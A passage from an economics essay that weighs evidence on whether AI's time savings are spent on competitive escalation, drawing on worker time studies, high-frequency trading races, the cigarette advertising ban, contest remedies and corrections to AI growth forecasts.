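Unpaid work is a bigger gap in the evidence. A lawyer who answers emails at ten at night usually adds nothing to her recorded hours. Gans's *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* presents an economic model in which workers give unpaid time to tasks they enjoy, so two jobs can look identical on the payroll but take different amounts of time. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, about a year before companies released models that could work alone on long tasks.

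Chatbots also created some work. 8% of users whose employers did not promote chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, and the share was about twice as high where employers did. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work was checking the quality of AI output or making sure its use followed the rules. Many teachers now had to detect homework written by AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot at work said AI had added to their workload, much as hospitals' billing computers once added to insurance clerks' work.

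### Time diaries

Time diaries can record the late-night emails that tax records miss. In the American Time Use Survey, people account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses these diaries from 124,385 people outside the technology industry from 2004 to 2023.

The survey has no questions about AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimated how exposed each occupation was. They used a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how closely each of about 9,000 highly cited AI patents matched the official description of each occupation's tasks. They added up the ratings for the latest five years of patents and ranked the occupations from 1 to 100. To study ChatGPT's release, they used another team's ranking of occupations by how much ChatGPT could help with their tasks. Neither ranking shows whether a given person used AI.

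Between 2022 and 2023, weekly work rose by 3.75 hours more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of the ChatGPT ranking than in one at the 25th. Leisure fell by about the same amount. Over the full 20 years, a similar gap in exposure to AI patents was associated with 2.25 extra hours of work a week, or 1.15 hours after allowing for lasting differences between occupations.

The 3.75 hours is hard to accept as an effect of ChatGPT. It is more than a tenth of the average working week in the survey, and it supposedly appeared within a year of the tool's release, when many people in exposed jobs had not yet used it. It is also about three times what Danish users said they saved a year later. The averages are noisy because each person described a single day, and anything else that affected office jobs differently from manual ones in 2023 could have widened the gap.

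Other American estimates show a much smaller increase in hours, or a decrease. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that average hours rose by only 12 minutes a week in occupations whose exposure to AI had grown faster. It attributes the rise to changes in who held the jobs and in the mix of part-time and full-time posts, rather than to individual workers putting in longer hours. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites an analysis by Dominski and Lee that linked rising exposure to AI with shorter hours.

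In their tests of competition, Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by how far AI helps workers with their tasks instead of replacing them. Moving up that ranking by a fixed distance went with 2.8 extra hours of work a week. The increase was 2.9 hours smaller where firms had the most trouble keeping skilled staff than elsewhere. It was 0.75 hours smaller where many employers were hiring for the same occupation, though chance could more easily explain that difference. Competition among firms for workers therefore seems to protect free time. When Jiang and colleagues write that hours grew most in "competitive labor markets", they mean places where workers have little bargaining power.

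Competition for customers seems to have the opposite effect. The increase in hours was smaller in industries where firms had more power over prices, by 1.55 hours on one measure and by a statistically uncertain 0.6 on another. Jiang and colleagues argue that where firms compete hard, customers get most of the benefit through lower prices or better service, so workers are no richer and have no reason to take more time off. Customers gain something here, unlike in the ten consultants' case. Time diaries can't show whether the extra hours went into better service or into the equivalent of longer proposals.

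### Eight months in one company

From April to December 2025, Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how employees at an American technology company of about 200 people decided what to do with the time AI saved them. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed the staff two days a week and interviewed about 40 people, including engineers and designers.

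Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that employees in the study took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent the AI instructions at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they worked during what used to be breaks. They also ran several AI processes at once while doing something else. They often did these things without being asked.

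Part of the attraction was that the work felt good. In the researchers' *Harvard Business Review* article, quoted by FlowingData (2026), employees thought of AI as a "partner" and revived tasks they had long put off. They also had to keep switching their attention and checking the AI's output. Ye told Counts that people spoke of momentum while working with the AI but, looking back, felt busier and less able to switch off. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognised this from his own work and called the productivity boost "exhausting".

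Some of the extra work was probably rebound, since finally doing a useful task has value whatever rivals do. Ye warns that extra work can turn into something closer to escalation as managers and colleagues come to treat the added effort as normal. Berry remembered the same thing happening with slide software at McKinsey. However, Ye describes this only as a cycle that can form, and the interview includes no figures on how often it did. The study also covers only one company, in an industry full of AI enthusiasts, and doesn't compare it with a similar company that doesn't use AI.

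### The extra 90 minutes

The claim that AI users work 90 minutes longer a day comes from ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026). ActivTrak sells employers software for monitoring what staff do on their computers. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), the company analysed 9,140 office workers at 467 firms between April and September 2026. The average workday span was 7.6 hours for people who didn't use AI and between 8.4 and 9.1 hours for those who did.

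Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, took this to mean that AI users work up to 90 minutes more. But a span runs from the first activity of the day to the last, including any time not spent working. Someone who sends a message at 8 a.m., spends two hours at the gym and with her children in the afternoon, and answers an email at 6 p.m. has a ten-hour span. If she skips the break and stops at 4 p.m., her span is eight hours for the same amount of work.

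ActivTrak's definition of heavy users also makes people who work long days more likely to qualify. Heavy users spent more than 45 minutes a day on AI, in at least five sessions. Suppose two analysts both use AI for 8% of their time. The one who works 9.5 hours reaches 45.6 minutes and can count as a heavy user, while the one who works 7.5 hours reaches only 36 minutes and can't. Heavy users would then have longer days even if AI had no effect on anyone's hours.

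Every group of AI users had an average span of at least 8.4 hours, so even light users, who spent less than ten minutes a day on AI, had days at least 48 minutes longer on average than non-users did. Such brief use is unlikely to add 48 minutes to a day. It is more plausible that people in demanding full-time jobs are more likely to try AI.

ActivTrak's other figures fit poorly with the headline. In a separate analysis, ActivTrak found that AI users had 17 more minutes of productive time a day than non-users (6 hours 34 minutes versus 6 hours 17 minutes). It also argued there that the people who use AI most deeply have shorter workdays. According to ActivTrak (2026), the average workday in its data was nine minutes shorter in 2025 than in 2023, although AI was spreading quickly.

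The table converts the main estimates to a five-day week. The Danish limit assumes a 40-hour week.

| Source | Who is compared | Extra time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbot users and similar non-users | None detected; at most about 50 minutes |
| *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* | Occupations with faster and slower growth in exposure | 12 minutes |
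| Jiang and colleagues | Occupations with high and low exposure to ChatGPT | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| ActivTrak, productive time | AI users and non-users | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| ActivTrak, workday span | Non-users and the AI users with the longest days | 7 hours 30 minutes |

Comparing the same people before and after they start using AI avoids some of these problems. In March 2026 ActivTrak did this for 10,584 people at 376 companies, covering the 180 days before and after. Fortune (2026) reports that time spent on email rose by 104%, time spent on chat and messaging rose by 145%, and no type of activity took less time.

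Increases that large, with no other activity falling, would add hours to the day unless people had spent very little time on those activities before. The increases are hard to reconcile with a 17-minute gap in productive time. People may also start using AI when they change jobs or join a big project, which would itself increase their email. To rule this out, ActivTrak would need to compare them with similar people who didn't start using AI over the same months.

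### Evidence of less work

A randomised trial by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues found the opposite result for email. Office workers who were given Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into their email and document software, spent less time on email. Copilot was assigned at random, so busier people couldn't choose to be in the AI group. Humlum and Vestergaard note that workers in the trial mainly used Copilot for tasks they could do without coordinating with others. Reading email is such a task, whereas shortening a meeting requires the other attendees to cooperate.

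Some workers say they take the time AI saves them as time off. *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle, 2026) describes Zoom research in which workers used AI to save 30 minutes a day, and some ran errands or exercised during working hours. Zoom sells AI tools for the office, so it benefits from this finding, just as ActivTrak benefits from a more worrying one. Both findings could still be true of the same person, since going to the gym at lunchtime doesn't shorten the time between the start and end of the workday.

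People now report far larger savings than the Danes did in 2024. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the consultancy BCG, 42% of non-managerial office staff who regularly used AI said it saved them at least a workday a week. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of recent users said they had finished tasks one to two hours faster. AI improved a great deal after the Danish survey, and BCG counted only regular users, so some of the increase is probably real. But Humlum and Vestergaard point to experiments in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

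If many people do save a day a week, they could in principle produce the same output in four days. *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day* (Gil, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders used this argument in September 2026 to call for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. The best-known British trial of a four-day week, at 61 companies, ran from June to December 2022, so it ended just after OpenAI released ChatGPT and can't show what AI makes possible. A new trial could show this by comparing companies that had adopted AI with similar ones that hadn't. It would also remove one obstacle to shorter hours, because nobody would fall behind a colleague if everyone at a company cut back together, although rivals at other companies could still work five days.

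### Why the time stays at work

Several explanations could account for workers using the time they save to do more work, and they predict different things.

Colleagues who are competing for promotion should want shorter hours for everyone, as the law associates studied by Landers and colleagues did. None of the studies of AI users measured this preference. Jiang and colleagues looked for fear of job loss in 2.6 million employee reviews on Glassdoor. In occupations more exposed to AI, complaints about surveillance were about 9% more common, but complaints about job security were not. This is evidence against rivalry driven by fear of job loss, though people who feel secure in their jobs may still compete for promotion.

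Competition between firms should lengthen hours most where customers can easily switch, and Jiang and colleagues found roughly this. The companies that build AI are an extreme case. In a February 2025 memo, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the sweet spot for productivity, and described the work as a race to build human-level AI. If every lab adds the same number of hours, none gains a lead, although the models may arrive sooner. The memo doesn't show how long people worked, and start-up engineers worked very long weeks before they had AI.

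Employers may also ask for more. Gabriela Mauch, who runs ActivTrak's research, told Bloomberg that "if we get some, we want more". If employers are responsible, hours should rise for employees but not for the self-employed. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern after the pandemic began in 2020, when many firms started to monitor staff at home. Among people whose jobs could be done remotely, employees in occupations better suited to AI monitoring worked 2.2 hours a week longer, while the self-employed did not. This is the clearest evidence for any of the explanations, but it concerns monitoring tools rather than chatbots. In Denmark, encouragement from employers increased chatbot use but did not change recorded hours.

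Interest in the work is the explanation that best fits the Berkeley observations, since employees took on extra tasks without being asked and enjoyed the first weeks of it. The writers in Stuart Card's study of word processors likewise kept revising when they had no one to compete with. An employer could test whether interest or rivalry was the reason by letting some staff use AI for a month on work that colleagues and managers wouldn't see. If they still took on as much, they would be doing it out of interest.

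Checking AI output differs from competition because it reduces the time saved in the first place. Suppose an employee uses AI to draft a report in ten minutes instead of two hours, then spends an hour correcting it. She has only 50 minutes left for leisure, useful work or competition. Checking should also take less time as AI becomes more reliable, but rivals would still have the same reason to outdo each other.

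## What separates the cases, and what has limited escalation

Danish employees who used chatbots worked the same hours as before, while applicants on Freelancer.com spent more time in total on each job. The table compares the five cases by the conditions that matter in contest models and by what researchers found afterwards.

| | Office computing | Job applications | Papers and grants | Books and music | AI users at work |
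|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prize fixed? | For budgets and some clients | Yes | Grants yes, conference places no | Mostly | For promotions |
| Is an evaluator's time the bottleneck? | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though ratings help | Unclear |
| Is the output useful apart from rank? | Often | Hardly | Papers yes, proposals little | Books yes, most AI music no | Usually |
| Do rivals have equal access? | Not at first | Nearly | Nearly | Nearly | Varies by employer |
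| Is there a ceiling on useful output? | In routine tasks | No | Rarely | No | Where targets are fixed |
| Hours | Flat at first | Flat per worker, up per job | Unknown | Unknown | Flat in the best data |
| Success rates | Unknown | Down | Down for grants, flat at one conference | Less revenue per book in most genres | Unknown |
| Results | Documents no better, productivity up later | No more jobs filled | Probably more mathematics, unclear elsewhere | Small gain for readers | Unknown |

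Competition tends to absorb AI productivity gains when the prize is fixed and the output has little use apart from winning it. Job applications and grant proposals meet both conditions, though the evidence for grants is weaker because the number of hours applicants spend is unknown.

A fixed prize isn't enough by itself for competition to absorb the productivity gains. Readers have limited time, yet they gained a little from AI books, because a book has value to anyone who enjoys it. Scarce attention doesn't separate the cases well either, since employers, reviewers and readers all lacked time. Most rivals could get the tools and few faced a ceiling, so the comparison can't show how much those two conditions matter, and the argument for them is mainly theoretical.

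These cases probably make absorption look more common than it is, because people are more likely to write about contests that a tool has visibly flooded. Suppose AI enters 100 kinds of work and competition absorbs the saving in ten of them. If researchers and journalists report on eight of those ten but only four of the other 90, two-thirds of the reported cases will show absorption, although the true share is a tenth. The Danish study is less open to this problem, because Humlum and Vestergaard didn't choose occupations by how much workers in them compete.

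### Trading in millionths of a second

Financial traders were competing on speed long before chatbots, and economists have measured this competition unusually well. A futures contract on the S&P 500 share index trades in Chicago, and a fund holding the same shares trades in New York. When the price jumps in Chicago, offers to sell the fund in New York are briefly too cheap, and the first trader to buy makes an almost certain profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that these price gaps typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. Faster cables and computers had raised the speed a trader needed to win, while the profit from each gap stayed about the same.

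Investors who don't take part in the race also pay for it. Suppose six equally fast firms see the price jump in Chicago at the same moment. One of them has an offer in New York that it needs to cancel, and the other five try to buy at the old price. The firm with the offer loses the race five times out of six. It covers the resulting losses by setting a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, so everyone who trades with it pays more.

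Ordinary market data don't show who lost each race, because they leave out failed attempts to trade. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average race was worth about £2. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

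This adds about $5 to the cost of a $100,000 trade, which hardly matters to a household with a pension. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make immediate trades 17% cheaper for investors, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks in one country, and their other estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

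The $5 billion is the prize firms compete for, and they may spend less than that on speed. In Hillman and Samet's all-pay contest, equal rivals would spend the whole prize. Real firms aren't equal, and the few that win most races probably keep part of it as profit.

Computers made trading much cheaper, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Little would be lost if all firms equally gave up most of the speed they have gained since then. If every firm reacted a thousand times more slowly, prices in Chicago and New York would still match within a fraction of a second, and few investors would notice.

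### Taking away the reward for speed

Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so being first by a millionth of a second is enough to win. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. If five firms wanted the same underpriced shares, they would have to outbid each other, and most of the profit would go to the seller. A firm that was 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before the auction, or one time in 10,000.

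One objection is that an exchange that switched alone might lose customers who want to trade immediately, while prices elsewhere kept moving during its auctions. Another is that the problem may be too small to justify rebuilding the market, because races cost most people so little. The exchanges also have reason to resist, because they would lose some of their income from data and speed. The venture capital firm a16z crypto, summarising a talk by Budish, notes that exchanges make their money from these rather than from trading fees.

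Several exchanges proposed a smaller change, a "speed bump" that briefly delays incoming orders. Aquilina and colleagues list five such proposals from 2015 to 2019. US regulators approved one from IEX, an exchange that holds orders for 350 millionths of a second. In 2020 they rejected one from Cboe that would have delayed only orders to trade against existing offers, because Cboe had not shown that it was fair to the traders it slowed down. Taiwan's stock exchange did the opposite that year, replacing its batch auctions with continuous trading.

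### The 1971 ban on cigarette commercials

Cigarette makers had no comparable choice, because Congress banned their advertisements on American television and radio starting in January 1971. According to *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, broadcasting had carried about 70% of the industry's advertising messages.

Because the ban covered every company, it came close to a test of equal cuts. Americans smoked slightly more per person over the next few years, which suggests that the commercials had mostly moved smokers from one brand to another. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) similarly found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban. But the test was imperfect because anti-smoking commercials disappeared along with the cigarette ones, as the Cato Institute recounted in 1979.

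Shi Qi's *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* reports that advertising spending fell sharply at once but passed its old level within five years. Qi attributes 26% of the recovery to learning, presumably about how to use the remaining media, and the rest to how competition in the industry developed over time.

Some of the money went into newspaper advertisements, on which cigarette makers spent $14 million in 1970 and $104 million in 1975. Their total spending on advertising and promotion rose from about $360 million to about $490 million over the same period, according to figures from the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, that aren't adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices rose by almost 40% in that time, so real spending had only returned to roughly its 1970 level. By the 1980s most of the marketing money went on discount coupons and payments to retailers. Coupons give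 smokers part of the money back, so less of that spending was wasted on rivalry, although cheaper cigarettes are bad for health.

The industry may still have spent its money better after the ban. *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* compared the industry's actual mix of labour, materials and marketing in each year from 1963 to 2002 with the cheapest mix that could have produced the same output. The cheapest mix contained no broadcast advertising, and the loss from using a costlier mix was about 89% smaller after the ban. The estimate has only eight years of data from before the ban.

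Studies disagree about whether the ban made the companies richer. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) found that the ban weakened competition and that higher profits followed. *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (Lamdin, 1999) found no gain in tobacco companies' share prices. Bihari and Seldon (2006) concluded that the ban reduced the companies' market power. Wooster and Gallet (2005) estimated that anti-smoking policies cost the industry about $1.5 billion between 1964 and 1971, but that total covers 23 events, so the ban itself could still have helped the companies.

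Whatever the industry gained may have come at the expense of newer brands. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers stuck to their usual brand more after 1971. Similarly, *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* found that Quebec's ban on advertising to children helped established cereal brands take market share from newer, less familiar ones.

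A ban on one form of advertising also leaves rivals free to use others. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, predicted that the 1998 American settlement, which ended outdoor cigarette advertising, would barely change total advertising spending. They expected a broader European directive to cut tobacco use by about 7%. Batch auctions go further than a partial ban because they remove most of the reward for being first, however a firm gets its speed.

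### Six remedies for the ten consultants

Tullock's model gives a rough idea of how different limits would work in a contest over documents. The table uses the earlier example of ten consultants bidding for a $100,000 contract, after AI has cut the cost of a page to $10.

| Rule | Pages submitted | Spent on writing | Paid to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 9,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| Fee of $990 per bid | 9,000 | $90,000 | $9,900 |
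| City draws two consultants by lot, and they compete | 5,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Limit of 90 pages per bid | 900 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Tax of $90 per page | 900 | $9,000 | $81,000 |
| City draws the winner from ten nine-page bids | 90 | $900 | $0 |

The table leaves out how well the city chooses, which matters most when the consultants differ a lot. It also assumes there are only ten consultants.

Caps on submissions per person help when a few people send a large share of the total, which doesn't seem to be the case on arXiv. A limit of one bid per firm would change nothing for the consultants, because each already sends only one. Caps most hurt newcomers and others with a low chance of success, because they need more attempts than established rivals do.

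A cap can also restore some of the information lost when applying becomes easy. If job seekers could apply for only ten jobs a month, each application would show real interest. The economists Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle tested this idea on a Korean dating site by giving people a few virtual roses to attach to their proposals. Proposals with a rose were more likely to succeed. A cap would help employers judge an applicant's interest, but not her ability.

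**Fees.** A fee works mainly by keeping people out. If cheaper entry had drawn in a hundred consultants, a $990 fee would bring the number back to ten. The city would have 90 fewer bids to read, but total spending on pages would fall by only $9,000. The city could use the fees to pay for reading the bids.

Fees put poor applicants at a disadvantage, because the same amount is a bigger sacrifice for them. Even small charges change behaviour. From 1997, students who took the ACT, an American college admissions test, could send their scores to four colleges free instead of three, which saved them $6 on a fourth. The economist Amanda Pallais found that most students then sent four, and that students from low-income families went on to attend more selective colleges. Better-off students also sent more scores, so some students may have taken the free number as advice on how many to send. A refundable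 deposit, or a waiver for people on low incomes, would reduce the harm.

**Lotteries among the qualified.** Drawing the winner from short, adequate bids almost eliminates the spending if the number of bidders stays at ten. But a nine-page bid costs $90, and a one-in-ten chance of $100,000 is worth $10,000. If anyone could enter, about 1,100 people would before it stopped being worthwhile. Together they would spend as much as the prize is worth and send the city 10,000 pages, more than it gets without any limit. A lottery therefore needs a restricted pool, such as researchers who may each enter once.

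Frankel and Kartik's model supports treating candidates alike when their abilities are similar. The strongest candidates lose from this, as does anyone who would have benefited from their work. In 2022 the British Academy began a trial of awarding small research grants by lottery among applications that meet its standard, and it has reported a more varied group of applicants. This may be fairer, but if a lottery attracts more applicants, assessors also have more to read.

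An agreed limit on hours helps people like Ana and Ben but hurts low-paid employees who want more hours. In the British trial of a four-day week, 56 of the 61 companies planned to continue afterwards. They had volunteered, though, so companies that expected trouble probably stayed out. Rivals that agreed on such a limit might break competition law, which is one reason industry-wide limits usually come from governments or unions.

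**Taxes on positional spending.** In the table, a $90 tax brings the price of a page back to $100, so the consultants write as little as they did before AI. They are no better off, but the city collects the $81,000 they would otherwise have wasted. Such a tax requires something the city can count, such as pages, which rules out taxing the evenings someone spends preparing for an interview.

Robert Frank has proposed a broader version, a tax that rises with a household's annual spending. The United States tried a narrower one in 1991, a 10% tax on the part of a yacht's price above $100,000, along with similar taxes on other luxuries. Yacht sales fell, boatbuilders complained of lost jobs, and Congress repealed the yacht tax in 1993. A recession had begun before the tax took effect, so it's unclear how much of the fall the tax caused. Still, the episode shows that people who make a positional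 good can lose their jobs even if its buyers hardly miss it.

**Tests that AI cannot take for applicants.** Employers can ask applicants to write under supervision, meet in person or do a short paid job. The main benefit of these tests is better information about ability. In Frankel and Kartik's model, they also reduce wasted effort if they favour able people more strongly than letters do, but the gain is modest when there are many rivals. With ten candidates for one place, doubling the strain elasticity from 1 to 2 cuts the waste from 90% to 82%.

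They also take employers more time than reading letters, and they are hardest on people who live far away, care for children or depend on software because of a disability. But a paid trial can help newcomers. On oDesk, an online marketplace like Freelancer.com, Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen applicants for short data-entry jobs. Those without previous experience on the site then found more work and earned more than similar applicants she hadn't hired, because other employers could now see how they had done.

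## What escalation means for forecasts of jobs and output

Anyone who forecasts jobs or growth from the time AI saves has to make an assumption about what happens to that time. Forecasters of job losses usually assume that employers cut staff, and forecasters of growth assume that people use the time to produce something else of value. If rivals instead use the time to outdo each other, these forecasts will overstate both job losses and growth.

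### Twenty million fewer jobs by 2000

Leontief and Duchin (1986), in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, used a table showing how much labor, and how much of every other industry's product, each of 89 industries needed per unit of output. They applied engineers' estimates of how much office labor computers would save, then calculated how many workers the economy would need. According to Attewell, the result was 11 million fewer jobs by 1990 and 20 million fewer by 2000.

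According to the National Academies' *Studies of the Impact of Technological Change on Employment, Skills, and Earnings* (1987), this forecast was for 8 to 12% fewer jobs in 2000 than the same output would require with unchanged technology. It did not mean that employment would fall below its 1986 level, and Leontief and Duchin expected no dramatic unemployment if the transition went smoothly. The growth in American jobs since then therefore doesn't refute them. A fairer test is whether offices needed much less labor for the work they did, and in Attewell's New York firms they mostly didn't. Computer applications that reduced staffing eliminated 1.7% of all jobs at these firms, while those that increased it added 3%.

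The input-output model wrongly assumed that a dollar of output would always need the same amount of paperwork. Its figures don't change with prices, so when computers made reports cheaper, firms in the model ordered no more of them. Real firms ordered many more, and in the offices Attewell studied, the extra work used up about 97% of the labor that computers could have saved.

Rivalry can't explain all of the extra work, because some of it came from ordinary business growth, which Leontief and Duchin allowed for. Cheaper output also attracts buyers where nobody is competing for rank. The National Academies review describes a study by Levy and colleagues, which found that between 1960 and 1980 new technology lowered prices and raised demand enough to increase employment in coal mining, iron mining and aluminum, but not in steel or cars. Autor (2015) argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*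 that forecasts of job losses also fail because automating some tasks raises the value of the tasks only people can do.

Another fault was that the model held every technology except computers constant, so it predicted that farming would gain jobs by 2000. According to Autor, farming's share of American workers had fallen from 41% in 1900 to 2% by then.

### From saved minutes to national growth

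Economists now usually start from tasks. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a standard result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Weighted by pay, about 20% of American work consists of tasks that AI could do or help with. Acemoglu assumes that using AI will be worth the expense for 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. Two experiments, one on writing and one on customer service, found time savings of 40% and 14%, an average of 27%. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% gain over ten years in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% because AI probably saves less on tasks with no clear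 measure of success.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* applies the same theorem to 100,000 conversations with its own model. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken a professional an average of 1.4 hours without AI, and that AI saved 80% of the time on average. If every American workplace adopted AI over ten years, output per hour would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and TFP by an extra 1.1%. The TFP gain would compound to about 11% over the decade, 17 times Acemoglu's estimate.

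Anthropic sells Claude, and its estimate leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after a conversation ends. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity* reports that Anthropic later cut the 1.8 points to about 1.0 to allow for tasks that AI fails at. Acemoglu's inputs, by contrast, probably understate the savings on individual tasks by a wide margin. The experiments used early chatbots, the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and neither calculation includes improvements in AI since then.

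Both calculations are correct only if the time saved on one task goes into something equally valuable. An accountant who finishes her invoices early can do another client's books, but a consultant who finishes her bid early spends the saved hours making it longer, which adds nothing of value to the economy.

### Correcting a forecast for contests

Let z be the share of the saved labor that comes from contest tasks, and suppose that escalation absorbs all of it. People then go on spending that time on the contests, so

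gain in valued output = (1 − z) × forecast gain

fall in employment = (1 − z) × forecast fall

| Forecast | As published | z = 10% | z = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief and Duchin: fewer jobs by 2000 | 20 million | 18 million | 14 million |
| Acemoglu: TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 0.59% | 0.46% |
| Anthropic: extra growth in output per hour, per year | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

Even at 30%, the correction is small next to the seventeenfold gap between the two growth estimates. Better figures on adoption and time savings would improve a forecast more than an exact value of z would. Escalation alone also could not have caused the miss in Attewell's offices unless 97% of the saved labor had been in contests.

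The true reduction may be smaller if escalation absorbs only part of the saving or if the extra output is partly useful. It can also be larger if the contest takes up more labor than before. This happened on Freelancer.com, where applicants together spent almost 60% more time applying for each job after ChatGPT came out.

The value of z can also differ a lot from contest work's share of all work. Suppose 10% of working time goes into contests, and AI saves 30% of the time there but only 10% elsewhere. Contest work then accounts for 3 of every 12 hours saved, which makes z 25%. Much contest work is writing, such as bids, applications and legal briefs, and AI is good at writing.

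### How much work is contest work?

Adair Turner, who once chaired Britain's financial regulator, argued in 2018 that automating production would push more people into zero-sum work. They would become lawyers on opposing sides, brand managers, or cybercriminals and the experts who defend against them. The direction he predicts is plausible, but his argument relies mainly on examples and doesn't yield a value for z.

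The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev counted something similar. They estimated that "guard labor", people who protect property and enforce rules, made up roughly a quarter of the US labor force in the early 2000s. But they included soldiers, prisoners, the unemployed and all supervisors, and some of what supervisors do, such as teaching a new cashier to use the till, isn't competition. In 1995, Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer estimated that a quarter of American income comes from persuading people. They used their own judgment to decide how much of each occupation was persuasion, and they included useful kinds, such as teaching.

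Studies of lawyers usually measure economic growth instead of the amount of contest work. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found in 1991 that countries with more law students grew more slowly, while those with more engineering students grew faster. This doesn't prove that lawyers slow growth, because poor institutions might both slow growth and create work for lawyers.

About 22% of the computer spending by the valve makers Peter Weill studied went to systems meant to win sales, judging by Attewell's account of Weill's figures. This is only a rough indication, because the figures cover 33 businesses in one industry in the 1980s. Such systems can also help customers, for example by giving them accurate delivery dates.

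Counting occupations can't show how much work is contest work, because most jobs mix it with other work. A lawyer may draft a will in the morning and fight a lawsuit in the afternoon, and occupational statistics don't show that a manager spends her evenings on bids. A better survey would ask workers, for each task, whether anyone would miss the work if they and all their rivals did half as much of it. Without such data, 10% and 30% are only illustrations.

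### Why GDP can mislead

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of final goods and services, excluding what firms use up in making them. Suppose two soft-drink makers each spend $10 million a year on advertising. GDP includes the drinks but not the advertisements, which are an intermediate input like sugar. If AI halves the price of an advertisement and both firms buy twice as many, they probably sell the same number of drinks, and GDP doesn't change. Advertising agencies appear more productive and soft-drink makers less so, because the soft-drink makers now use more advertising to sell each drink.

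Tutoring that parents buy counts as final output. Suppose they spend $10 million a year preparing children for a school with a fixed number of places. If AI halves the price of a lesson and they buy twice as many, they still spend $10 million. But statisticians adjust for the lower price and record twice as much tutoring, so real GDP rises by $10 million at the old prices. The school still admits the same number of children. The children may have learned something useful from the extra lessons, but GDP would rise by the same amount if they hadn't.

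GDP is therefore roughly right when firms escalate against each other, since it shows no gain, but it overstates the gain when households do. GDP also rises when escalation creates work for public officials, because statisticians value most government services at cost. If a city hires five people to read longer proposals, their pay adds to GDP.

Acemoglu tries to estimate how misleading GDP could become by separating out new tasks that bring in revenue but harm people, such as manipulative advertising, addictive social media and the arms race between hackers and security staff. He draws on an experiment in which college students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but would also pay $19 a month to get everyone in their social network off the platform. They resemble Ana and Ben, who each gain by working 60 hours but would both prefer 40. Acemoglu infers that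 every $53 of revenue comes with $19 of net harm, or 36% of revenue.

He then adds up revenue from social media and digital advertising, spending on IT security, and a guess at what attackers spend. The total is 2% of US GDP. If new AI tasks brought in that much, GDP might appear to rise by 2% while welfare fell by 0.72%. He calls these numbers merely suggestive, and they are probably too high. He counts the worldwide revenue of Google's and Facebook's parent companies but compares it with US GDP alone. Most of that revenue also comes from firms buying advertisements, which are an intermediate input and so wouldn't add to GDP directly. The welfare estimate also relies on students' feelings about TikTok, which are a poor guide to the harm done by an arms race in IT security.

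### When AI agents do the competing

The correction for contests assumed that people do the extra work. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could do it instead. In the ten consultants' contest, AI cut the cost of a page from $100 to $10. If the $10 pays only for computing, the consultants still spend $90,000 on each contract, but all of it goes to AI providers. That money used to pay for 1,500 hours of people's work at $60 an hour. People lose those hours, but the consultants are no richer and the city pays no less. If someone still has to check every page, and $4 of the $10 pays for that, people keep 600 of the 1,500 hours.

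The forecast of job losses then becomes more accurate, while the forecast of output stays too high. If agents do a share k of the extra contest work,

fall in employment = [1 − z(1 − k)] × forecast fall

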